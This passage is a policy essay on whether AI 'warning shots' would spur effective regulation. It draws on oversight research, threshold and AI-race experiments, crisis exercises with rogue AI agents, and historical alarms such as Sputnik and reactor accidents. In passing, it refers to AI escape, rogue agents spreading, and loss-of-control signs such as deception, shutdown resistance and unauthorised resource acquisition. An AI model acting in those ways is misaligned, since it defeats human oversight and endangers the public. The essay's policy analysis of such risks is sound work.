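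The best evidence on whether oversight works comes from *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025), which studied improper payments, such as benefits paid to people who don't qualify. Progress is easy to measure, and both parties want to reduce these payments. In the years after a hearing, an agency's rate of improper payments fell by only about a tenth of what the White House budget office had described as a successful yearly reduction. Across the programmes with estimates, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. Hearings will probably achieve even less with AI, where legislators disagree about the goal and cannot cut a private company's budget.

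Ban and Hill also found that reported improper payments tended to rise in the year of a hearing, probably because agencies had begun to look harder. A government that starts to monitor AI should expect reported incidents to rise for the same reason, even if AI is not becoming more dangerous.

Counting alarms can also understate their influence. *A Theory of Strategic Oversight* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1995) presents a model in which an interest group can win concessions just by threatening to sound an alarm. An AI company might likewise add a safeguard to avoid public criticism from a respected evaluator, though this depends on the company believing that legislators would listen.

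### Focusing events and policy windows

An incident that reaches the whole country can overcome some of this inertia. In Kingdon's account of policy change, a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood develop largely separately, and advocates can join them during a short period called a policy window. A disaster draws attention to a problem and may change the mood, but a proposal must already exist.

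Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a focusing event fairly strictly. It must be sudden and rare, harm an identifiable place or group (or suggest that greater harm is possible), and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Officials and industry then have little chance to agree on a reassuring explanation before the public hears about the event. An AI escape that a company discovers in its own logs and announces three months later would be a poor focusing event, however dangerous it was.

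The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 met the definition. Congress had debated liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so it had draft laws to work from when it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes shows the effect of such preparation. Scientists and engineers had organised to press for safer buildings, so earthquakes led to debate about preventing damage. No comparable group had organised around hurricanes, and the debate after them was mostly about relief.

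Researchers tend to study events that are already famous, so it is hard to say how often such changes last. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest usually fades once people see what a solution would cost, but that agencies and programmes created at the peak often survive. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, gave shipowners until 2015 to finish replacing single-hulled tankers, by which time few voters were thinking about the spill. But COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people by common estimates, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. An alarm about AI is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect if governments quickly create an agency, a budget or a legal deadline.

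### Leicht's case against wake-up calls

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks advocates are relying far too much on a future shock. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he compares them to the French officials who responded to German rearmament in the 1930s by hurrying to finish the Maginot Line. France had acted on the warning, but its fortifications suited the previous war, and the German army went around them in 1940.

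Leicht first questions whether a useful shock will come. If safeguards stop careless or amateur misuse, the first people to get past them may be skilled and determined, and the first visible harm could be enormous. Job losses may come too gradually to make headlines. Near misses also attract little attention. If an AI agent orders a pathogen and the seller becomes suspicious at the last minute, most voters will never hear of it, even though specialists will discuss it for years.

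A shock could also come without anyone connecting it to AI. If a cyberattack causes a blackout, investigators may take months to establish that the attackers used AI. By then the government may have tightened the security rules for power companies and turned to other issues. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to get much better at identifying AI's role quickly. The advice is sound, particularly if news outlets settle on an interpretation within days, as some advocates believe.

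Even a shock that people blame on AI may concern the wrong problem. A fake video that causes a stock-market panic would probably lead to rules about fake videos. A wave of layoffs would bring unions and employers into the debate, and they may regard AI safety researchers as part of the industry that caused the layoffs. Leicht recommends building alliances with these groups beforehand.

Leicht's most pessimistic claim is that only the first shock will matter much, because parties will then have taken positions and passed laws that later shocks can't easily change. The history of American drug law suggests otherwise. Congress passed a major law in 1906, a stronger one in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and another in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad. Reformers built on the earlier laws each time. But 56 years passed between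 the first law and the third, and if AGI is only a few years away, Leicht may be right in practice.

### Alarms that weaken the ability to respond

A larger disaster gets more attention but can leave a government less able to act on the danger from AI. The usual example is a pandemic caused by a virus that someone designed with AI. Officials would have to deal with full hospitals, closed schools and a shrinking economy, while AI companies might carry on almost as before, since much of their work can be done remotely. If AGI were two years away and the emergency lasted eighteen months, the government would have six months left to deal with AI.

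The disaster could also increase demand for AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn. If a hostile country used AI to attack the power grid, the public would probably blame that country and want better AI for defence.

Governments can still act quickly in some emergencies. In early 2020 many of them closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks, which few people would have thought possible a month earlier. Stopping large training runs would take far fewer officials than a lockdown, if the government already knew where the data centres were and had the legal power to act. Emergencies therefore mainly hinder responses that need long negotiation, such as a treaty, or that need staff who have been moved to emergency work.

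The severity of an incident is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be for policy. A moderately harmful accident that investigators can quickly trace to an AI system might produce better policy than a catastrophe whose cause is uncertain. Nobody can choose which comes first, which is another reason not to depend on either.

### Whether laws need a shock

One objection to Leicht is that strong safety laws seldom pass without a shock, so advocates have little choice but to wait for one. The 1938 drug law supports this view. Reformers had introduced a bill in 1933, but Congress argued about it for years until the poisonings made further delay embarrassing.

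A count of laws that followed disasters leaves out the disasters that led to no law. Suppose there are 100 disasters, nine of them each lead to a major law, and one more major law passes without a disaster. Then 90% of the major laws followed a disaster, but 91% of the disasters led to no major law. Disasters could therefore be almost necessary for legislation and still be an unreliable way to get it.

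Governments do not always need an alarm to act. Acid rain did its damage slowly, but in 1990 Congress still capped the pollution that caused it. Kingdon observed that some policy windows open on a schedule, for example when a programme comes up for renewal or a new administration takes office. Advocates can prepare for those dates without guessing when an accident will happen. Leicht accepts that a shock can help people who have prepared for it, so he and his opponents disagree mostly about how much to stake on one.

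### Paying for monitoring before an alarm

The case for monitoring is strongest when a government cannot repair the harm afterward. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI accident that would do $50 billion of damage, and monitoring would prevent half of such accidents. If the government could repair 90% of the damage after an alarm, monitoring would save an average of $50 million a year. If it could repair only 10%, monitoring would save $450 million a year. A monitoring programme that cost $100 million a year would be worth funding only in the second case.

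Monitoring also makes alarms work better. Inspectors who can see unreleased systems are more likely to expose a lie, so honest warnings become more believable. Investigators who already have access to company records can determine sooner whether an AI caused an accident. Because legislators get little credit for this work, a safety funder may have to pay for some of it at first, for example by training evaluators a government could later hire.

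Congress may need a permanent body to find problems early. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, which discusses a proposal by Elaine Kamarck, says that Congress still responds to scandals but has become less willing to look for problems in advance. Kamarck's proposed office would give Congress early warnings about federal agencies. An office for AI would also need access to private companies, and Congress would have to grant that access by law.

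Such an office would need to know which signs to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grades the evidence from level 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. At level 3, they form a consistent pattern across several incidents in real use, and at level 5, people can no longer correct the system.

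A scale like this is most useful if a law sets in advance what will happen at each level. In the model of McCubbins and colleagues, the president or either chamber of Congress can block a new restriction after an accident. But if the restriction is already law and takes effect automatically, any one of them can block its repeal. Choosing the level is difficult. The institute finds that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments and in deployed systems, so a rule that applied at the first sign would take effect at once, while one that waited for level 5 would come too late. A threshold at level 3 would leave more time to act, but a false alarm could then impose a restriction that was hard to remove. Legislators could limit that risk by having the restriction expire after six months unless investigators confirmed the danger.

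## What laboratory games, survey experiments and crisis exercises show

Lawmakers who want a restriction to take effect automatically have to decide beforehand what level of danger will trigger it. In laboratory games about a shared disaster, people cooperate far better when they know what threshold they must not cross, even if they do not know how bad crossing it would be. Researchers designed most of these games with climate change in mind, and the players are usually students with a few tens of euros at stake. Companies may respond differently, because they have less clear incentives, far more money at stake and investors to answer to.

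### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the game in 2008. They formed thirty groups of six students and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, or €20 a player, the members kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they risked losing everything they had left, with a probability they had known from the start.

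When that probability was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. When it was 50%, one group did, and when it was 10%, none did. The failures at lower risk were partly reasonable. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20. In a group that pays nothing, a player keeps an average of €36 if the risk is 10%, €20 if it is 50% and €4 if it is 90%. Paying was clearly worthwhile only at 90%, and half the groups still failed at that level. Convincing people that a disaster is likely therefore helps but does not ensure that they act together.

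In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students from the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution.

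When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of the ten groups bought enough chips. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. Players in these groups proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged almost 16 each, but then bought fewer than eight.

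The collapse occurs because an extra €1 chip costs its buyer more than it is worth to them when the threshold is uncertain. The chip returns 5 cents to its buyer, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. But if the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the last player can save €15 by spending €6.

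### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The same reasoning gives the widest range of uncertainty, φ, at which full cooperation is still an equilibrium:

φ = X/(c − b)

X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is what the buyer gets back from it. With these stakes, φ is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by comparing ranges on either side of the line, all centred on 150. Each row of the table covers ten groups of ten students.

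| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 (the other 6 had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the later paper probably reuses the data from those groups. The middle rows are new and fit the prediction well. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 left the average threshold unchanged but reduced the success rate to zero.

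The formula also implies that a worse disaster makes cooperation easier. If each player stood to lose €30 instead of €15, φ would double to 31.6 chips, and groups that faced a range of 20 or 30 chips should be able to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this prediction. The size of the disaster matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because every contribution within the uncertain range reduces the danger.

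After an AI alarm, people would probably be in the same position as the groups in the last row. An escaped AI might convince everyone that the danger is real, but they still wouldn't know which level of capability is too dangerous or how much safety work would be enough. Governments could set a clearer threshold themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If governments cut off the supply of AI chips to any company that trained a model above an agreed size, companies would know exactly what size would trigger the penalty, even if nobody knew at what point AI became dangerous.

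### A warning halfway through the game

In those experiments, players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. A public alarm about AI would change what people knew after they had made many of their decisions. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) came closer to this situation by adding a surprise warning to Milinski's game.

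In one experiment, 240 people at the University of Western Australia played in groups of six, and each player started with $40. A group whose contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth of ten rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Each condition had ten groups.

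| Information about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 in round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 in round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no clear effect on contributions and did not make the groups safer. A group that pays less than $120 becomes less likely to succeed as the range narrows around $120. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, but this increase was not statistically significant, and ten groups in each condition are too few to show whether the warning improved the chance of success.

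Even the groups that responded to the precise warning left little margin for error. Paying $132 ($22 a player) would have made a group completely safe, but only two of the ten did so. Most aimed for about $120, although that left a 50% chance of losing nearly everything. Companies that took an alarm seriously might likewise do roughly what they expected to be enough, when a little more would make them much safer.

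The timing of the warning matters because a group could collect at most $24 a round. A group that had paid nothing before round 6 could still collect $120 in the last five rounds. If the warning had come before round 8, a group that had paid nothing by then could have collected only $72. Hurlstone and colleagues note that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, when it may already be too late to stop. An alarm precise enough to produce cooperation may therefore come too late for cooperation to succeed.

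The warning came as a surprise, so the experiment does not show how people behave while they are expecting one. Hurlstone and colleagues think that knowing a warning is coming could make it more effective or encourage wishful thinking. Researchers could test the effect of expecting a warning by telling half the groups at the start that better information would arrive in round 6. If those groups paid less in the first five rounds, that would be direct evidence for Yudkowsky's fear that people who expect an alarm put off the work.

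### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race in which, unlike in a threshold game, players gain by getting ahead of each other. They paired people online as rival companies developing a new technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won a prize.

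Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. That risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round would therefore keep the money 40% of the time if the maximum was 60%, and 10% of the time if it was 90%.

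This large difference had no detectable effect on how often people chose unsafe development. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would also matter. Neither prediction held among the 338 participants whose choices they analysed.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Like the students in the smoke-filled room, these players seem to have decided what to do partly by watching someone else.

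The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice in one version of the analysis, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another. For players who had just taken a risk against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han carried out all these analyses after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

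If companies behaved like these players, an alarm that only made the technology look more dangerous would do little to slow them, while seeing a rival slow down would do more. Companies' expectations about their rivals are also important in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But in this experiment the level of danger stays fixed during a race, and a setback hits only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone.

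In a closer test of an alarm, a setback would hurt both players, and experimenters would tell them halfway through that the risk was higher. Some pairs would hear the news together. In other pairs, each player would hear it privately, without learning whether the rival had heard it too. If the pairs who heard it together slowed down more, that would support the claim that an alarm works through common knowledge and not just by persuading people one at a time.

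### What moves the public

Governments also respond to voters. Researchers can study how voters react to an AI incident by showing some people a report of one and others an unrelated story, then comparing their support for rules, pauses or safety spending. Opinion polls taken after a real incident lack that comparison group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test that used messages about AI risk instead of incidents. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group.

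Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but people rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment among society's most important problems. Someone can sincerely support a pause in a survey and never mention it to a politician.

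The test is better evidence about campaigning before an alarm than about what an alarm would do, because people who read a message have to imagine a disaster they would remember after a real warning shot. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves argue that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. They also argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities. A warning shot might give people a similar reference point for AI.

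Some of these writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical reason to look for effective messages. They hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the largest risks, but Leicht's warning about rules that address the wrong problem applies here too.

### Forty-three simulated races

Crisis exercises use participants who know the subject and give them much more freedom than laboratory games do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, some in secret, as they compete to build AI that would change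 society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The game's last turns resemble an alarm with a very short lead time, although the game has no fixed moment of alarm. As that AI gets close, the governments often start to negotiate. They usually fail to agree on terms, and one side often breaks a deal signed in a hurry. Some games then end in cyberattacks or military force. The best outcomes come when players recognise the problem early, build trust over years of game time and agree on strict verification.

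Gruetzemacher and colleagues give only rough frequencies for what happened in their games. When all research is public, technology companies almost always end up racing. They stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it in their own work. In most games, governments compete through their companies, for example with funding or contracts. In "a large minority" of games they compete directly, which usually requires nationalisation. The term here includes public-private partnerships, so the figure doesn't show how often a government took over a company.

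Players who act firmly on safety early in the game sometimes shift to other goals later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that real governments could become complacent in the same way, and that perhaps only a warning shot would regain their attention.

The game's design explains some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that did not act early, which helps explain why governments were usually too slow. The three people who ran the games also helped design them, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and later wrote up the lessons. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The failure of late negotiations is more informative because the players had to find the terms themselves, but experienced diplomats might do better than students or AI researchers playing that role.

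### Officials respond to a rogue AI

RAND's exercises begin with the crisis itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They did not think the United States could both deter China and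 get its help.

In the second half, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. In all four runs, players then called for international cooperation, including with China. They also wanted officials to set up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis. This is encouraging, but nobody was playing China. The exercise shows that Americans in this position may want to cooperate. Intelligence Rising, which includes a Chinese team, shows how hard it can be to reach an agreement.

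In every run, at least some players responded to the alarm by arguing that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. The same event therefore led to calls for cooperation with a rival and for faster work on at least one kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted the push for faster work, and the exercise suggests that it could come from officials as well as from companies with products to sell.

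Players also repeatedly asked for things that the government would have needed to prepare beforehand: a way to trace the attack quickly, a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and a plan to follow. RAND designed the exercise to produce such a list, so the requests do not prove that preparation is the best use of money. The finding about attribution is more persuasive because players wanted to respond differently depending on who or what they thought was responsible. If investigators cannot explain an AI incident for a week, two nuclear powers could move towards conflict when they most need to cooperate.

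Four runs of one scenario cannot show how often real officials would react in these ways. But RAND runs such games often enough to turn some into experiments. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Smith and colleagues say some future players may be able to trace the attack quickly. If RAND chose at random which groups could do this, it could measure how much the ability changes their advice.

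Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Comparing these with the rogue-agent exercises would help test whether a deadlier incident can leave a government with less attention for its cause. Finding that players facing the pandemic spent most of their two hours on hospitals and borders, while those facing rogue agents spent theirs on AI, would support this view.

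## What earlier alarms did to research spending and rivalry

Crisis exercises last a few hours, so they cannot show whether governments keep paying for research after an alarm fades. Past alarms can, though none closely resembles an AI alarm. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Americans concluded that a rival was ahead, which gave their government a reason to speed up. After a reactor failed at Three Mile Island, many Americans concluded that nuclear power was dangerous, which was a reason to slow down. An AI alarm could easily provide both reasons. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory, officials in Washington would learn that such systems are hard to control and also that China can build them.

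### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. American scientists were already worried about Soviet science. *The National Science Foundation*, Mazuzan's history of the agency that funds much of the country's basic research, notes that the agency's budget had risen substantially in fiscal years 1957 and 1958. By the summer before the launch, all but five states had summer institutes for science teachers.

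The National Science Foundation (NSF) had a budget of $40 million for fiscal 1958, the year in which the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It had $134 million for fiscal 1959 and nearly $500 million by 1968. These figures exaggerate Sputnik's effect, because the budget had already been growing by about 50% a year, from $3.5 million in fiscal 1952. At that rate it would have reached $60 million in fiscal 1959 and $135 million in fiscal 1961, so Sputnik may have brought the money forward by only about two years. But few agencies grow that fast for long, and growth might have slowed without Sputnik. The increases of the mid-1960s also had other causes, such as baby boomers starting university. In the early 1970s, Congress cut back or ended many of the programmes that had helped universities expand.

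Much of the new money paid for research capacity. NSF accounts for fiscal 1959 show that $64 million of its $133 million in commitments was for scientific manpower, mainly training. Support for basic research rose from about $25 million to almost $65 million, according to NSF's *Program Activities of the National Science Foundation*. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 added student loans, graduate fellowships and help for schools that taught science, mathematics and foreign languages.

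*Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, published by the Science Coalition, a group that campaigns for such funding, says that Congress doubled total federal research and development spending within four years of Sputnik. Congress also created NASA in 1958. By 1966 the space agency was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4% of the federal budget, mainly to put people on the Moon, according to the magazine Distillations. Most of the response was meant to help the United States catch up with the Soviet Union, and little of it went to making missiles or nuclear weapons less dangerous.

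The arms competition also intensified. President Eisenhower had never thought of satellites as a race and considered the reaction to Sputnik excessive, but he agreed to raise defence spending to a level he believed unnecessary because he had to work with Congress and the press, which shared the alarm. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing a "missile gap" and then decided to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, many more than the Soviet Union had at the time. Khrushchev's boasts about missile production had fed the same fear, so Sputnik was not the only cause.

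### The fall of France

An earlier alarm about a rival had a similar effect on research. On 14 June 1940, the day Paris fell to the German army, the engineer Vannevar Bush and a few colleagues met President Roosevelt to warn him that the United States was unprepared for modern war. Within two weeks Roosevelt created a committee to put civilian scientists to work on weapons, and a year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, give its yearly spending:

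| Fiscal year (from July) | Spending |
|---|---|
| 1941 | $6.2 million |
| 1942 | $39.6 million |
| 1943 | $142.5 million |
| 1944 | $162.5 million |
| 1945 | $167.5 million |
| 1946 | $17.9 million |

Wartime research funding stopped almost as soon as the war did, but some of its effects lasted for decades. In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) found that places with a large share of the wartime research, including the areas around Boston and what became Silicon Valley, went on to produce more inventions, companies and jobs. Preliminary evidence suggests that this growth did not depend on continued federal money. Skilled people and companies had gathered in those places, and they attracted others.

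Fear that Germany might build an atomic bomb first also made the Americans less patient. They pursued five ways of producing the bomb material at once, and they designed and built enormous factories before they had learned from pilot plants what could go wrong. Two of the five methods had failed by early 1943. Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, so for most of this period the Americans were racing a country that was no longer competing. An AI company that relies on rumours about a competitor could misjudge it in the same way.

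### Reactor accidents and reactor orders

A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. The accident exposed people living within 16 kilometres to only about 4% of a normal year's background radiation. American power companies still cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders afterwards, and nobody began building a new reactor in the country for about thirty years.

It is hard to say how much of this the accident caused. Construction starts around the world had been falling since 1977, because demand for large power stations had weakened after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates had made them expensive. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) compared construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, allowing for differences in energy use. It found that the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, reduced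 starts worldwide but that Three Mile Island did not. In some regions Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years.

Csereklyei's data leave out nearly all the plants that companies abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island, so she may have underestimated that accident's effect. An earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which she reviews, found that both accidents reduced construction. She does think an accident usually has a lasting effect in the country where it happens. Governments in other countries responded in very different ways.

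| Country | Response to an accident | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Held a referendum after Three Mile Island and decided to close all reactors by 2010 | Most were still running in 2010 |
| Italy | Voted in 1987, after Chernobyl, and closed all four plants | Voted against a return to nuclear power in 2011, after Fukushima |
| Finland | Halted plans for new reactors after Chernobyl | Began building one in 2005 |
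| Germany | Disconnected about 8 gigawatts after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest | Closed the last reactors in April 2023 |

After Sweden decided to close its nuclear plants, its government still approved fuel for new plants and the construction of more. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei discusses, concluded that the referendum would not have happened without the accident, and that party leaders called it mainly for short-term political reasons. After Chernobyl, a far worse accident much closer to Sweden, party leaders came under immense public pressure but did not speed up the closures. A government can therefore make a dramatic promise after an alarm and then fail to keep it, particularly if the deadline is thirty years away.

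Countries that were already building reactors also tended to keep building them. Fuhrmann expected Fukushima to deter mainly countries without a nuclear industry. If AI follows this pattern, an alarm would do more to keep new countries and companies from starting to develop AI than to stop those already developing it.

Reactor construction also shifted toward other countries. Berthélemy (2012), in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, studied twelve market economies that began 237 reactors between 1974 and 2008 and cancelled 51 of them, 41 in the United States. Over the same years the rest of the world began 141, including 25 in Russia and 22 in China. As construction declined in the twelve countries early in this period, it increased elsewhere. Most foreign governments did not slow down when the United States did, though there is no sign that its slowdown led them to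 speed up.

### What happened to reactor research

Berthélemy also counted about 8,000 patents on reactor technology from the twelve countries. He found that inventors filed fewer of them when their country cancelled reactors, as the United States and Germany did after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. His estimates imply that inventors in a country that cancelled one 1,000-megawatt reactor would file about a third fewer reactor patents that year than if it had cancelled none. That figure depends heavily on how his formula treats the many years without cancellations. Some companies also cancelled reactors for financial reasons that had little to do with accidents. In an unpublished draft, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) also conclude that Three Mile Island reduced nuclear innovation.

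By contrast, going from one safety inspection per reactor each year to two was associated with about 20% more patents, although the result is less clear for the patents that later inventors cited most. This suggests that regulators can encourage research by checking whether companies meet a standard, while cancelling projects removes the customers who would have paid for the results. Berthélemy could not separate patents that made reactors safer from those that made them cheaper, so he cannot show that safety research fell.

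Governments did not make up for the decline in private research. Public spending on reactor research in the twelve countries reached nearly $2 billion in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, and had fallen to $300 million by 2003.

The accidents also changed what researchers studied. Wilkie reports in *Europeans Focus on Environment* that operators and regulators throughout the West reassessed reactor safety after Three Mile Island, whereas research after Chernobyl concentrated on the fallout's effects on the environment. One likely reason is that Western countries did not use Chernobyl's Soviet reactor design, so they had less to learn from its faults. An AI accident at a company with unusual methods might likewise lead to more research on the damage than on prevention.

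Some effects took much longer to appear. *Inventing Green* (Mehic, 2026) compared parts of Sweden that received different amounts of Chernobyl fallout because of rain. The more exposed areas later produced more patents on environmental technology, with no change in their total number of patents. The difference emerged only in the early 2000s, mainly among people who had been young at the time of the accident. An alarm may influence which careers children choose, but with AGI a few years away, that effect would come too late.

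### Natural disasters and protective patents

Reactor companies pay for safety research from reactor sales, so an accident that ruins those sales can also reduce the research. Natural disasters do not create this problem, because they are not caused by a product whose sales pay for the research. Miao and Popp (2013), in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, studied how disasters affected patents in up to 30 countries over about 25 years. They allowed for each country's usual rate of patenting and for worldwide trends.

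Miao and Popp found that all three types of disaster they studied led to more protective patents. After an earthquake that killed 1,000 people, the extra patents on earthquake-resistant buildings in that year and the next five added up to 19–24% of a normal year's output. The equivalent total was 88%, or about 15% a year, for flood-control patents after a flood that killed 1,000 people, and about 20% for patents on drought-resistant crops after a drought that cost $1 billion. They generally found no effect after five years. The increase in building patents may partly reflect stricter building codes, which governments often introduce after an earthquake.

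Disasters abroad had much smaller effects, and foreign earthquakes did not lead to more patents on earthquake-resistant buildings. *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation* (Keding and Ritterrath, 2025) found that French and German inventors whom a disaster had personally affected later produced 8.2% more green patents. An AI accident that harms people in one country may therefore do little for safety research in another, even if both countries use the same systems.

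Miao and Popp conclude that private companies are unlikely to develop much protection before the damage occurs, which is a reason for governments to pay for some of it earlier. But they measured patents and could not tell whether the inventions saved any lives.

AI safety research is closer to reactor research than to flood control, since AI companies do much of it. If an alarm led to a long pause in sales, those companies would have less money for safety research just when people wanted more of it. Governments and funders could prevent this by arranging to cover some of the cost, which they did not do for reactors.

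### Coronavirus research after SARS and COVID-19

Governments can start funding research quickly during an epidemic, but they also stop quickly. By 1 July 2003, SARS, a respiratory disease that had emerged a few months earlier, had killed 811 people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was already inviting applications for research on it, according to The Scientist's *Bright Outlook for SARS Research Funding*. Research Professional News' *Infectious disease outbreaks see huge spikes in R&D funding* reports that coronavirus research funding peaked sharply in 2004, and again in 2015 after the related disease MERS, but was very low in other years.

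The virologist Bruno Canard told Medical Xpress (2020) that European countries had started coordinated programmes after SARS but that these lost their funding because of the 2008 financial crisis. InSight+'s *For experts who study coronaviruses a grim vindication* reports that in the United States, Brenda Hogue and her colleagues set aside the SARS vaccine they were developing when funding dropped in 2008. For these researchers, the alarm had lasted about five years. Some decline made sense, because SARS had disappeared by then and a vaccine trial needs an outbreak.

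*Blind Spot*, by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, puts NIH spending on coronavirus research between SARS and early 2020 at nearly $700 million, or about $40 million a year. By April 2021 the NIH had awarded $3.9 billion in COVID-19 grants. This surge was also brief. Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted $6.7 billion in public and charitable grants worldwide for coronavirus vaccines in *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*.

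| Year in which the grants began | Share of the 2020–2025 total | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51% | $3.4 billion |
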